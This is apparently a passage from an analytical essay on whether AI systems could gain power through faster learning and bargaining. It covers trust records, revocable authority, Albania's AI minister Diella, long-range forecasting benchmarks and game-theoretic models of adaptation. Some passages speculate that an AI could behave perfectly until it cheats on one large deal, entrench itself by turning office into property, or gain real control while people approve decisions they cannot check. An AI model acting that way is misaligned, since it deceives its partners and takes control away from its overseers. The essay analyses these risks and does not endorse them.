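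Trust often comes from a record of kept promises, and software can build one quickly. If a negotiator breaks her word in a share p of her deals, the chance that she keeps it in n deals in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if she keeps her word in all 8,000 deals of her career, her partners can be fairly confident that she breaks it less than once in 2,700 deals. The company with 10,000 copies of a negotiating program could match her record in about two hours. After a day of 100,000 deals with no broken promises, its partners could be equally confident that it breaks its word less than once in 33,000 deals.

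A long record of small deals is weaker evidence about a large one, though, because a system that planned to cheat on one enormous contract would behave perfectly until then. The record also belongs to a particular version of the program. If the company retrains it every night, yesterday's 100,000 deals are evidence about yesterday's program, and the more it learns overnight, the less they show about today's. Fast learning therefore makes a reputation for reliability harder to build. A company could slow down the updates or have outsiders test each new version, but either would reduce the speed that was supposed to give it the advantage.

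### If someone has already granted the authority

Much of this view no longer applies if AI systems have authority comparable to people's. Patel and Grace both stress how hard it would be for an AI system to get rights, office and recognition, but here we assume it already has them. The remaining question is whether anyone can take them back.

Human authority can also be revoked. A client can dismiss an agent, a prime minister can dismiss a minister, and in Britain a company's shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority, whatever the director's contract says. An AI system with the same rights would face the same risks. Property is harder to take away than an office, so an AI system that wanted to keep its power would benefit from using its offices to acquire property while it still held them, as human officials have often done.

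The right to dismiss someone is only useful if dismissal is affordable. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent does work worth w a year more than the best replacement would do. Replacing the agent costs R once, and the company will need the work done for T years. If the agent starts to take x a year for itself, the company gains by dismissing it only when

x > w + R/T.

If w is 2 million, R is 3 million and T is three years, the agent can take up to 3 million a year before the company would gain by dismissing it. If a rival system is just as good, w is zero and the limit falls to 1 million a year. The replacement is the company's fallback, so the same logic applies as in the sale of the machine. Fast learning raises the limit by raising w, but only if the agent improves faster than its rivals. A company can hold R down by keeping its own records and maintaining a second supplier.

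Speed also matters before anyone notices a problem, because cancelling an agent's authority generally doesn't cancel the contracts it has already signed. If an agent signed 100,000 contracts a day, a company that needed an hour to react would be bound by about 4,000 more.

Real control can also pass to an AI system while a person keeps the formal right to decide. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) showed in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that a superior who lacks the information to judge a proposal will usually approve it, so the better-informed subordinate makes the decision in practice. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting something similar, with AI making most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's longtime head, Tim Cook. Such a chief executive could still overrule the AI but might no longer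 know when he should.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person required to approve every decision would either approve decisions without real scrutiny or lose out to competitors who skip the step. They prefer periodic audits, live monitoring, limiting an AI system's access to what its job requires, and making its actions reversible. These measures suit purchase orders better than treaties, since a government can't easily reverse a treaty once the other side has acted on it.

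It also matters who can withdraw authority. In the 1760s a later ruler of Bengal, Mir Qasim, tried to remove the East India Company's tax advantages and lost the war that followed. The British Parliament had more success because it controlled the Company's charter and the Company had no army that could threaten London. Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773, put it under a government board in 1784 and took India from it in 1858. The people of Bengal had no control over the charter and no protection from the Company's army. For them the change came a century late and only replaced one foreign ruler with another.

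### Albania's AI minister

A few organisations have given AI systems formal titles. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. Hong Kong law doesn't recognise software as a director, so VITAL's influence depended on the human partners agreeing to respect its advice.

Albania went further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a member of his cabinet. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), Diella was to manage and award all public contracts, and Rama said this would make the process "100% free of corruption". A week later Diella, shown as an avatar in traditional dress, told parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

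Awarding every public contract would, on paper, give Albania's virtual minister, Diella, a large power, but the presidential decree on the new government made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running it. Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders* reported that tender decisions would move from the ministries to Diella step by step, and that Diella's legal authority was still undefined. An opposition politician, Gazmend Bardhi, called the appointment potentially unconstitutional. Before the appointment, Diella had been an assistant on the government's online portal, where it had helped to issue about 36,600 documents.

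The handover seems to have been slow. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, May 2026), an Albanian policy paper, traces the procurement role to a public statement by Rama. SamSearch's *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency*, a notice for companies that bid on government contracts, dates the new system only to "before 2030". It is unclear whether Diella has awarded any contract by itself. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told the German broadcaster DW that the appointment was a political distraction that left the opposition debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

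The government has also promised 83 AI assistants for members of parliament by the end of 2026. *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, lists their tasks as recording sessions, briefing members on what they missed and suggesting responses during debates. Rama's party won 83 of the 140 seats in the 2025 election. If the assistants go only to its members, they will have better tools than the other members, but people will still cast the votes.

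The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), separates power that people exercise through automated systems from power that the systems might exercise themselves. So far Diella fits the first description. For example, Anila Bisha, the actor whose likeness the avatar uses, is suing for €1 million in damages. DW reports that the defendants are Rama, the Council of Ministers, the state's information technology agency and the private company that helped produce the avatar, but not Diella itself.

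Rama could presumably end Diella's role as easily as he created it, since the ministries still have staff who know how to run a tender. That could change if the step-by-step transfer goes ahead and those staff leave. A future government would still have the formal right to dismiss Diella, but it would have to rebuild the procurement offices first.

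## The view that faster learning adds little to long-range strategy

An official may not learn for years whether a decision was right. In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI systems would have much less of an advantage in such long-range decisions than in most other work. They expected AI systems to surpass people at programming, hacking, marketing and much else within a few decades. But they doubted that this would extend to strategizing, one of the AI superpowers Bostrom lists, because they think the world is too unpredictable to reward plans more elaborate than people can follow.

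### Prediction over longer horizons

Every strategy depends on a prediction of its results. Barak and Edelman describe how the error in such predictions grows with the horizon, the time between the prediction and the event. Over a short horizon, an elaborate model is much more accurate than a simple rule such as "assume the long-run average". As the horizon lengthens, the model's error rises until it is no more accurate than the simple rule, and beyond that point more skill, data or computing power makes no difference.

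Weather is their main example, and the mathematics of chaotic systems shows why the returns diminish. Suppose that a small error e in measuring today's conditions doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts

t = 2 log₂(E/e) days.

Halving the measurement error e extends a useful forecast by two days, no matter how accurate the measurements already are. To extend it from 10 days to 20, a forecaster needs measurements 32 times as accurate, and to reach 30 days she needs them to be 32 times as accurate again.

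Skill may extend political forecasts further than the comparison with chaotic systems implies. Barak and Edelman say they use "chaotic" loosely, and one well-known result suggests a gentler decline. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a reprint from The Economist, cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead. Their horizon was five times as long, but still less than a year. Another fivefold improvement would extend it to about four years, roughly the length of a parliament, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

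A better forecaster could have a real advantage in negotiating next year's wages. But if two sides are fixing a gas price for the next 20 years, neither knows much about the final years, so a faster learner has little private knowledge to exploit. It could still gain by recognising how little anyone knows and asking for a clause that reopens the price after five years, which an overconfident partner might agree to for little in return.

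### AI engineers and AI chief executives

Barak and Edelman separate short-term goals from long-term ones by how soon someone can judge the result. Other engineers can test a bridge design before anyone drives on it, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with much confidence until the company has tried it. They therefore expect AI to improve more on human engineers than on chief executives, and they cite the Swedish test scores, in which doctors outscored both politicians and chief executives.

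Proponents of this view illustrate it with two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI systems run the other entirely. This comparison is fairer than one between unaided people and AI, because people facing an AI strategist would have AI tools of their own. Both firms have AI engineers, so the fully automated one needs a better strategy to win.

The human chief executive can use an AI adviser whose reasoning she can follow. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss and show how this would raise the firm's market share. An AI chief executive might instead choose a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess, which can be justified only by working through a vast tree of moves and replies. The board couldn't check such a plan and would have to keep following it for years before it paid off. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board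 would agree to this.

They also doubt that such plans would work. If a plan needs 20 replies to go as predicted, and each prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, all 20 will be right only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). A good strategist would change the plan after each surprise, but then most of the benefit comes from reacting well over short horizons, and humans can get help with that too.

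A reader objected in a comment on the essay that an AI system needs only one brilliant long-range plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. The objection is fair against their full title, which says without qualification that AI won't take over the world by playing "3-dimensional chess", their term for plans too elaborate for people to follow. It is weaker against the claim that such plans are usually a poor bet, because the system would also have to know in advance which plan would work.

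Another reader questioned the division between engineers and leaders. Scientists sometimes follow a research programme for decades, while many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. If leaders mostly face short-term problems, the skills that Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to have would cover much of a leader's job. This objection seems a more serious problem for their argument, at least in ordinary politics.

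People assisted by AI also need to understand the help they get. Barak and Edelman are optimistic about this, because checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. Physicists took centuries to discover quantum mechanics, yet undergraduates can now learn it. Chess is a less encouraging example, since teams of people and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s but probably wouldn't now. Whether the same happens in strategy depends partly on whether an AI system can practice it anywhere near as much as engines practice chess.

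### Too few results to learn from

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to a reward. Barak and Edelman argue that this training signal can shrink exponentially with the horizon. Suppose that the reward comes only after H steps and that each step has a chance q of leading to a dead end. The share of attempts that reach the reward is

(1 − q)^H.

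If q, the chance of failure at each step, is 1 per cent, 37 per cent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 survives 1,000. A system that almost never receives a reward can hardly learn which early steps were good. AlphaZero faced an easier problem because chess allows few moves at a time and a program can return to an earlier position to try another, which is impossible in real coalition talks.

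Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding intermediate steps or by starting with a system that already avoids most dead ends. If q, the chance of hitting a dead end at each step, falls to 0.1 per cent, 37 per cent of attempts survive 1,000 steps. So the exponential decline is a reason to expect difficulty, as Barak and Edelman present it, but it doesn't prove that long-range training must fail.

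The shortage of real outcomes is harder to get around. The company with 10,000 copies of a negotiating program gets 100,000 results a day, while a national election produces one result every few years. Suppose a party wants to know whether a new campaign strategy raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. If it uses the old and new strategies in n elections each, the standard error of the difference in win rates is about

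√(0.49/n).

For a difference of 0.1 to be twice the standard error, n has to be 196, so the test takes 392 elections, or 1,568 years at one every four years. Vote shares carry more information than wins. If other factors give them a standard deviation of 5 points, the party could detect a gain of 3 points in about 45 elections, or 180 years. Faster learning doesn't help, because a system that absorbed each result in a second would still have to wait four years for the next one.

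A party can get more data from smaller contests. In Britain, voters in 650 constituencies choose their members of parliament on the same day, so a party could randomly vary its leaflets between them and compare the results overnight. But it can't test its choice of leader or coalition partner this way, because it makes those choices once for the whole country.

Parties also use polls and donations as early signs of success. Suppose an early sign has a correlation of r with the final result, and a party tests N strategies and picks the one with the best early sign. If both measures follow a normal curve, the party's expected gain is r times the expected maximum of N random draws, which is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 strategies and 3.9 for 10,000. If r is 0.2, people who test 100 strategies gain 0.5 standard deviations and an AI system that tests 10,000 gains about 0.8, so testing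 a hundred times as many strategies adds only 0.3. If r is 0.8, it adds about 1.1. Fast testing therefore helps most where early signs are reliable, which is often the case for decisions that can be judged quickly.

AI systems can also practise on past events. According to the Hindustan Times article, AI forecasting companies give their bots snapshots of past data, ask them to forecast something that has already happened, then adjust the bots and run them again. People can't practise this way on events they remember, but an AI system can if its training data didn't include the outcome.

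Testing rules on past elections more quickly doesn't increase the number of elections to learn from. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 rules for picking winners on 50 past elections, and each rule is no better than a coin toss. The luckiest will typically get about 36 right, or 72 per cent. A system that generates rules faster will find worthless ones that look even better. It can also learn the wrong habits from past questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that expecting slow change is a good rule for short-term questions but may be a bad one over longer periods.

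Simulations can supply as many outcomes as researchers want. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute use Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Real elections can't be replayed this way. An opposition party may win because the economy is already bad, and if the economy then stays bad, voters may wrongly blame the new government.

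A strategist has to know what its own choice would cause, so it needs to do well on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these questions. The experts he spoke to thought that AI systems still trailed the best human forecasters on them. Simulation could help more with wage talks than with a 20-year treaty, because a company can check its simulator against thousands of real wage negotiations, while there is almost nothing to check a treaty simulator against.

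### Learning on the job

People who run campaigns and negotiate treaties don't see hundreds of results either, but they learn something from the few they get. An AI system could try to do the same after its release. Barak and Edelman doubted that this would add much. They estimated that an average worker reads or hears about 10 pages a day, or some 2 million tokens a year, and expected developers to train future AI systems on about a trillion tokens. They equated this with 5 million years of a worker's reading, but a trillion divided by 2 million is 500,000. The error doesn't affect their argument, because a year at work would still add only two parts in a million to what the system had already read.

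However, the number of tokens is a poor measure of what someone learns at work. A new diplomat can improve a great deal in a year on her 2 million tokens, because they concern her own job and the people she deals with. The comparisons with chess players and children also suggest that people gain more than software from each new example. Running many copies of the software could make up some of the difference. If 10,000 copies each took in as much as the diplomat, they would collect 20 billion tokens a year, or 2 per cent of the trillion.

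A released AI system can keep notes or look up past cases, but in 2026 it still usually needs retraining to build lasting skill into the model itself. Improvement tends to come from developers, as in the tournaments for AI forecasters run by the website Metaculus. Metaculus left its own bots unchanged throughout the spring 2026 season, and their instructions had stayed much the same since 2024. Outside developers could rewrite their bots' instructions or switch to a newer model during the season, and nearly all the leading developers who answered a survey used recent OpenAI models. Anyone bargaining against such a system could often rent the same underlying model.

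### What tests in 2026 measured

Barak and Edelman's 2022 remark that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is now out of date. Developers have since used it widely to train language models in mathematics and programming. Software can often check answers quickly in those fields, so this progress is compatible with their argument about feedback.

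AI systems can also complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it was under four minutes. But METR measures only how long the work takes. Someone can check the result of some 16-hour tasks the same day, while the effects of a treaty that takes no longer to draft may take ten years to appear.

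Forecasting tests bear more directly on the disagreement about strategy. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. Evidence at the time supported this prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared AI systems with superforecasters using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

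The institute's test, ForecastBench, combines "dataset" questions about figures such as share prices with "market" questions from prediction platforms. The market questions more often concern one-off events and require more judgment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led on the market questions in April 2026, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the nearest AI system. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

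By July, the gap had nearly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the leading system, from Cassi AI (p = 0.41). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

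AI forecasts may also add little to what others already know. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for market questions. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by August scored worse than that price. None reliably beat it, including the superforecasters. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion about AI models but finds that superforecasters added much more information than the models in the one round with published human forecasts. In bargaining, a forecast that only matches the market gives little advantage, because the other side can look up the price too.

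Some AI developers do seem to beat the markets. The Hindustan Times article reports that the company FutureSearch had made 6 per cent since June on an initial $100,000, and that a developer behind another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Successful gamblers attract more attention than unsuccessful ones, so these cases are weak evidence of how well AI forecasters do in general.

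Metaculus compares its bots with professional forecasters on the same questions, which avoids the problem of an old baseline. When an event happens, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b is the probability the bots gave it and h is the probability the humans gave it. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 82 per cent of the humans'. The ten best bots together averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. By summer, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, their average was −0.26, too small a gap to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

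AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest. In September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, so the result is less informative than the matches against professionals.

| Test | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
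| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Mostly short-term questions | Best AI system statistically level with superforecasters |
| Metaculus bots against professionals, spring 2026 | Questions resolving from January to May | Bots averaged −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37) |
| Metaculus bots against professionals, summer 2026 | One season | Bots averaged −0.26 (p = 0.935) |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Four months | AI systems came first, second and fifth |

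Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans therefore still holds, but narrowly, since the strongest comparisons so far show AI doing about as well. AI's rapid improvement makes the prediction look less safe than it did in 2025. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests one reason. Robert de Neufville, the forecaster who wrote it and who has worked with Preseen, used to think that human judgment gave people a lasting advantage. He now thinks people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour.

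None of these tests reaches the horizons Barak and Edelman had in mind. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but mostly the shortest-range ones have resolved so far. Alexander knows of a study of 25-year forecasts, but it covers only human forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7 per cent after five minutes, but the forecast can't be scored until 2040. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

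The tests suggest that an AI system can already forecast about as well as the best human forecasters for deals that play out within a few months. But people who use AI can get the same forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A small union preparing for wage talks can now afford much the same forecast of next year's inflation as the employer can.

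## The view that quick adaptation can weaken a bargainer

A fast learner can keep adjusting to whatever the other side does. On the fourth view, this can weaken it in a negotiation, because a bargainer who always makes the best of its circumstances lets the other side decide what they are.

O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, uses a classic example from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* to explain how a party that adapts quickly can end up with the worse half of an arrangement. Two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves first loses, but both would much rather swerve than crash. One driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other can see it. He can no longer turn, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

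In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel is a commitment that works only if the other driver sees it happen and believes there is no spare under the seat. The other driver must also still have his own wheel, since two drivers who throw theirs away at the same moment will crash.

Commitment has the same strengths and risks in the sale of the machine, where the seller would accept at least 40, the buyer would pay up to 80 and Nash's solution gives a price of 60. If the seller can commit to accepting no less than 75, the buyer's best reply is to pay 75 and gain 5. But if he has already committed to paying no more than 45, the sale fails and they lose the 40 they could have shared.

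### The Red King effect

Biologists have studied cases where neither side plans a commitment and one changes more slowly than the other. They usually expect the faster side to win. For example, a predator has to evolve quickly or its prey will escape. The University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) explains that biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

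Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, modelled two species that both gain from cooperating but compete over how the gains are divided. They found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share.

A small game shows how this can happen. Sellers from one large population meet buyers from another in pairs, and each either insists on the better terms or yields. The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

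| | Buyer insists | Buyer yields |
|---|---|---|
| Seller insists | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Seller yields | 1, 2 | x, x |

Here x is what each gets when both yield, and it lies somewhere between 0 and 2. Let s be the share of the other population that insists. Insisting earns 2 from each yielder and nothing from an insister, or 2(1 − s) on average. Yielding earns 1 from each insister and x from each yielder, or s + x(1 − s). So insisting is better when

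s < (2 − x)/(3 − x).

Suppose first that x is 1.5, so two yielders do well together. Insisting then earns more than yielding only if less than a third of the other population insists. If half of each population insists at the start, yielding earns 1.25 and insisting earns 1, so both populations begin to yield more.

Now suppose the sellers adapt three times as fast as the buyers. In the standard model, a habit spreads in proportion to how much it earns above the average. By the time the share of sellers who insist has fallen to a third, 47 per cent of the buyers still insist. After that, buyers meet so many yielding sellers that insisting pays better, and more of them return to it. The sellers keep yielding because they still meet enough insisting buyers to make yielding the better reply. Eventually every buyer insists and every seller yields, so the buyers get 2 per meeting and the sellers,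 who adapted faster throughout, get 1.

The result reverses if x is 0.5, which means that two yielders waste most of the gain. Insisting then pays better than yielding as long as less than 60 per cent of the other side insists. From the same half-and-half start, insisting earns 1 and yielding earns 0.75, so both populations begin to insist more. The fast sellers reach 60 per cent when the buyers have only reached about 52 per cent. The buyers then do better by yielding, and the sellers get 2. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, put the changeover at x = 1. Above that value, yielding pays better at first and the slower side has the advantage, while below it insisting pays better at first and the faster side does.

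Even a huge difference in speed has a limited effect in this model. If the sellers adapt almost instantly and the buyers barely adapt, then with x at 1.5 the sellers yield when more than a third of the buyers insist at the start, and insist otherwise. If every starting share is equally likely, the buyers get the better terms two thirds of the time, compared with half the time when both sides adapt equally fast. Against these faster sellers, the buyers average about 1.67 per meeting and the sellers 1.33. Making the sellers even faster wouldn't change these figures, because speed has no effect on the one-third threshold.

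O'Connor found a similar limit when she simulated two populations dividing 10 units. Members of each population could demand 4, 5 or 6, and both sides got nothing if their demands totalled more than 10. One population adapted between one and ten times as fast as the other. As the difference grew, the slower population became more likely to end up with 6 and less likely to end up with 4, but the effect levelled off.

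The faster population probably concedes because the low demand earns the most at first. If demands of 4, 5 and 6 are equally common on the other side, demanding 4 always succeeds and earns 4. Demanding 5 succeeds two thirds of the time and earns 3.33 on average, while demanding 6 earns an average of only 2. A population that adapts quickly therefore moves towards 4 first. When the low demand is below 3, O'Connor finds a Red Queen effect instead. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, for instance, the average earnings are 2, 3.33 and 2.67, so a quick adapter has no reason to start with the low demand.

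### What can reverse the effect

Small changes to these models can give the advantage to the other side. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) describes a model in which members of two species cooperate in groups and one species evolves eight times as fast as the other. The faster species did better when cooperation brought no extra reward, but a large enough extra reward gave the advantage to the slower one.

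The number of partners also mattered. A slow host could do better when it alone dealt with many fast-evolving partners, as a fig tree does with the wasps that pollinate it, but the faster side did better when many hosts dealt with many partners. A single government buying from many AI sellers looks more like the first case, and an open market looks more like the second. This is only an analogy, though, because prices and contracts work differently from pollination.

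The effect can also reverse over time. Veller and colleagues added random changes in behaviour, which occasionally push the two populations from one arrangement to the other. They also separated several causes of faster evolution, one of which is a stronger response to payoffs. With x at 1.5, a population that responded more strongly did worse in the short run and better in the long run. With x at 0.5, the reverse was true.

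In Veller and colleagues' model, a shorter generation time, the closest thing to raw speed, made almost no difference in the long run. A population that changes more often is more likely to be the one that moves into a new arrangement, but also more likely to be the one that leaves it. These effects cancel out in the model's exactly solvable case, where random changes are very rare.

For populations of about 50, the long run began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. If everyone on both sides revised their bargaining habits each night, 1,000 generations would take less than three years. In large populations that respond strongly to payoffs, the long run may not arrive on a realistic timescale. Whichever arrangement formed first then tends to last, so the early advantage would matter most.

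When one side's gain is always the other's loss, however, Veller and colleagues found that faster evolution was an advantage in the long run, whatever made it faster. Two traders racing to buy the same underpriced share are in this position, but negotiators usually aren't, because both lose if they fail to agree.

### Learning from experience and staying steady

O'Connor found the same effect among simulated agents that learn from experience, as people do, rather than evolving like species. Each agent remembers the last few demands it met from the other group and chooses the best reply. The two groups differ only in size. With 18 agents in one group and 2 in the other, a member of the small group meets the other group nine times as often as a member of the large group does, so it adapts to the other group much sooner.

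When agents could demand 4.5, 5 or 5.5, the larger group became almost certain to get 5.5 once its share of the population was high enough, so the effect was no longer limited. When the low demand was 1 or 2, the smaller group had only a slight advantage, because most runs ended in an even split.

If a few AI agents trade with a large human population, they are the minority, so they deal with people all the time while most people rarely deal with them. If AI agents later make up most of the traders, people will be the ones who have to keep adapting. In O'Connor's model, people could then lose a share of the gains because they are in the minority, even if they bargained as skilfully as the software.

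Quick learners do worse when the other side starts out hostile. O'Connor let agents open with a high demand when they first met a member of the other group. With a low demand of 3 and a nine-to-one majority, the larger group got the high share in about 20 per cent of runs when these hostile openings were rare and about 85 per cent when they were common. She found the same pattern when the population already expected the smaller group to accept less. If people distrust AI agents and begin with harsh offers, an agent that adapts after its first few deals may learn to ask for less, while a slower one might hold out until people made better offers.

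Attitudes to risk also matter. When O'Connor allowed nine demands, from 1 to 9, the quicker learners had a slight advantage. That advantage became a disadvantage when she made the agents risk-averse, because they then preferred a small but certain share to a chance of a larger one. Risk aversion is a bigger problem for a person selling her only house than for a company that makes 100,000 deals a day, because the company's losses can average out.

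O'Connor connects her results with an earlier model by the economist H. Peyton Young, in which one side can draw on more past deals than the other. Bargainers with a longer memory react less to the other side's mistakes and end up with more. As the gaps between possible demands shrink, the most stable division approaches Nash's solution, with each side's weight depending on the length of its memory. If the seller of the machine draws on three times as many past deals as the buyer, her weight is 0.75 and the price is 70, the same price she would have got by being a much better haggler.

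Young's model favours a company that pools its records. After ten refusals in a row, a human negotiator may decide that she has been asking for too much, but ten refusals would barely change what a company concludes from 100,000 results. The company learns faster than she does and also reacts less to any single deal. In the model, the person with the shortest memory also determines the terms for everyone on the same side, so AI copies that share one memory would do better than people whose experience varies widely.

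Some experimental evidence suggests that information matters in bargaining. The economist Edoardo Gallo modelled groups that share news of past deals through a network, then had people play the bargaining game. O'Connor reports that groups with fewer connections did worse on average. Gallo's experiment concerned how much information each group had, so it doesn't show that slow learners do better.

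### Playing against a program that learns

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem with one player on each side. The player who learns uses a no-regret algorithm. Its regret after a number of rounds is

the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight − the learner's own total payoff.

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Many widely used learning algorithms have this property, which seems useful for a negotiator.

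The other player can exploit it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare him with a leader who announces his strategy before the other side responds. If V is the leader's best possible payoff per round, they show under mild assumptions that a committed player can secure at least

(V − ε)T − o(T)

over T rounds. The margin ε can be as small as he likes, and o(T) is a loss that becomes negligible per round as T grows.

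In the game of insisting and yielding, V is 2. The committed player insists in every round, so whenever the learner also insists, the learner gets 0 instead of the 1 it could have had by yielding. A no-regret learner can't keep making this mistake. If its regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for many standard algorithms, it will insist in roughly 100 of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The committed player then averages about 1.98 per round. A faster learner would make fewer mistakes, which would bring the committed player's average even closer to 2.

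Deng and colleagues found that the learner's opponent can't get more than the leader's payoff if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, if the learner has only two actions (as it does here), or if the learner uses a more demanding rule called no-swap-regret. A learner following this rule also checks whether it would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

When there are three actions and the learner is less careful, the committed player can sometimes do better than a leader. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the committed player chooses the row and the learner chooses the column, with the committed player's payoff listed first.

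| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A leader can get at most 0 in this game. If he plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and he loses 2. If he plays Bottom less often than that, none of the learner's replies gives him more than 0.

But suppose the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far. The other player plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. The other player then switches to Bottom. Left's total soon falls below Right's, and Middle lost so much in the first half that its total catches up only at the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for most of the second half, which gives the other player 2 each time and an average of about 1 per round over the whole game.

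The learner has almost no regret, because no single column would have done noticeably better in hindsight. Yet each time it played Right, it would have earned 1 more by playing Middle. The no-swap-regret rule can prevent this extra loss, but a committed opponent still gets the leader's payoff.

Deng and colleagues assume that the committed player knows what the learner wants, but real negotiators often lack this knowledge. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, showed that without it, no method secures the leader's payoff against every no-regret learner. Even if the learner has only two possible sets of payoffs, some learner can respond in a way that leaves the committed player short of the leader's payoff by a fixed amount per round in one of the two cases.

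A player who knows something about how a learner updates can experiment to find out what the learner wants, then commit to a strategy. Zhang and colleagues examined two such cases. In one, the learner has two actions and improves its payoff at every step. In the other, it uses a particular algorithm with known settings. They also cite an earlier result by Brown and colleagues, which suggests that the same approach works against learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of the game. Such a learner has to react quickly, which may be why its reactions reveal so much. An AI negotiator therefore has reason to keep its learning rule secret, which is harder if anyone can rent the same model and experiment on it in private.

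Commitment also becomes less reliable when there are several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) describes two learners that each choose between two options and get the same payoff from either, as long as they match. A third player gains 1 if they match on the second option and nothing if they match on the first. The learners start on the first and stay there, because neither would have done better with the other option. In another example, the learners cycle through three combinations and the third player loses an average of 1/3 per round, although any stable outcome would have given him at least 0.

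D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for a committed player facing learners that meet a stricter standard. The player can still secure what he would get if the learners coordinated in the way that suited him least. In coalition talks, a party that announces its terms first may be left out of an arrangement that suits the other two and that they have already settled on.

### What more computing power can achieve

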